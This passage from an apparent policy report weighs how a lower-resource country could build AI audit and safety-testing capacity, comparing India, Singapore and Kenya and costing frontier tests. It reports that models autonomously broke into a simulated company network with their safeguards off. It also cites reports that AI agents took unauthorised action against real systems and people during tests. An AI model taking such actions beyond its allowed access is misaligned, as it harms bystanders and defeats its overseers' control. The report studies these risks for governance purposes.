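If the register and document review take one year each and partner audits take two, the four years would cost about US$334,000, roughly what the full in-house team costs in 15 months. This schedule is a guess, and the medicines regulators' experience suggests it is somewhat fast.

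Parliament can pass the whole law at the start and bring its duties into force as the office becomes ready. The yearly review of all 30 systems would begin only after the auditor general confirms that officials can repeat an audit alone. A government that dislikes audits could use this condition to put them off forever, for example by refusing to fund the partner. The law should therefore make the reviews compulsory from a set date, perhaps six years away, unless parliament votes in public to postpone them. The office could still audit a system earlier, with a partner's help, if an incident report suggested people were in danger.

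### The routes India and Singapore took

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 and spread the work across universities and other research bodies. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) had argued that an institute would give India expertise, keep it involved in international discussions, and help head off burdensome regulation. Only the first aim has much to do with finding faults in AI systems. An institute could achieve the other two without auditing any of the AI tools used in hospitals.

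Spreading the work makes sense in a country with many strong universities and little money for a central laboratory. But researchers choose projects they can publish, and a university can't make a lender hand over its records. The hypothetical country could use the Indian approach for its partner audits, with the data protection office obtaining the records and university statisticians helping test the system.

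Singapore started with tools that companies can use to test their own systems. It released AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit, in 2022 and later added Moonshot for language models. By mid-2024, Mohanty and Bharadwaj report, it had given the role of an institute to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University instead of building a new one. Singapore's testers later did much of the work in the international network's joint exercises.

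Firms may speak more openly in voluntary tests because they can't be fined, but those with bad products are the least likely to volunteer. Singapore also had the money to fund software that others now use for free. A lower-resource state has no reason to write its own version and would do better to spend the money on test questions in its own languages and raters who speak them.

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, compares existing and planned AI safety institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including Brazil, India and Kenya. It warns that new institutes may not be able to copy older ones, because the new ones have less money and face different risks, such as low digital literacy. It recommends that they include civil society, universities and companies in their governance, seek a larger role in international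 work, and choose carefully where to spend their technical and financial resources.

These aims conflict in a small office. A board with many outside members can keep a minister from suppressing a report, but someone has to prepare its meetings, and a company on the board may be selling the systems being tested. International work takes the office's only specialist away from audits. The invented country could start with a small advisory panel that includes patients' and borrowers' groups, and skip most international meetings until it has a second specialist.

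Kenya shows that a country doesn't have to take the stages strictly in order. Its Kiswahili tests for the international network were a contribution no other member could easily have made, even though Kenya had no AI regulator. But those tests don't show whether the software in a Kenyan hospital is safe, and a government could mistake contributing to international testing for ensuring that AI is safe at home.

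### What frontier testing costs

Testing a frontier model can be cheap. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest simulated company network. Both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was US$168. At that price, a hundred runs would cost the invented country US$16,800, less than half an official's salary.

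The US$168 cost of a run doesn't include building the network. The institute had to design a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in, then work out whether the models had really succeeded. It pays a specialist up to about US$195,000 a year, enough for roughly 1,160 runs. Even this experienced team made a setup error that gave the models extra starting access. The models also ran with their safeguards off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange, and faced no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that they would succeed against a company whose staff were watching for attacks.

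Such a test also quickly becomes too easy. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026, but by December a model had beaten its hardest one. The institute now needs a harder network to tell the next models apart. An office that takes two years to build its first network could easily finish with one that every new model can beat.

A shortage of chips is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because testers can reach commercial models over the internet and pay for each use. The shortage does matter to anyone who wants to run a large model locally. Dias cites a study that found 75% of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15% in China, with only 33 countries hosting data centres able to train or run AI.

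Safety during the tests is harder to ensure. Schwab and colleagues report that AI agents have taken unauthorised action against real systems and people even in the British institute's tests. If a small office let a hacking test spread to a hospital network, it would do more harm than its findings could justify.

### Whether to aim for the fifth stage

Most lower-resource states shouldn't build a frontier laboratory. Excluding computing costs, ten specialists at the British institute's top pay would cost US$1.95 million a year, about two thirds of the invented country's data protection budget. Even if they found a dangerous model, the country would have little power over its developer. Schwab and colleagues cite the writer Anton Leicht, who argues that states without a frontier developer can achieve most by governing how AI is deployed. His argument is hard to dispute for a country that hasn't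 yet audited its own benefits system.

The best argument for a state having its own frontier testing laboratory is that it would otherwise depend on foreign institutes. These could stop sharing results, or their governments could lose interest, and the Delhi centre already sees a general shift from safety towards innovation. A state with no experience of frontier testing may also struggle to tell a careful foreign report from a poor one. But its own laboratory would still depend on foreign developers, who decide who gets access to their models. One specialist who reads foreign reports closely and takes part in a joint test every year or two could learn to judge them for a small fraction of the cost of a laboratory, and several countries could share such a specialist through a regional unit.

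A large country has a stronger case for building its own testing laboratory. India and Brazil have universities that can train testers, markets that developers want to keep, and enough AI users to justify the expense. Even there, the laboratory should have its own budget so that it doesn't draw staff away from auditing hospital and welfare systems.

A smaller state can contribute what others lack. Its share of a joint language test might cost about US$10,000, including travel. Later, it could offer a more specialised test. If most of its people pay by phone, two engineers might spend six months building a simulated mobile-money network, for an estimated US$50,000. A larger institute could then run the models against it. The country would learn whether an AI agent can steal from the kind of accounts its citizens use, which a test on a simulated European company might not reveal.
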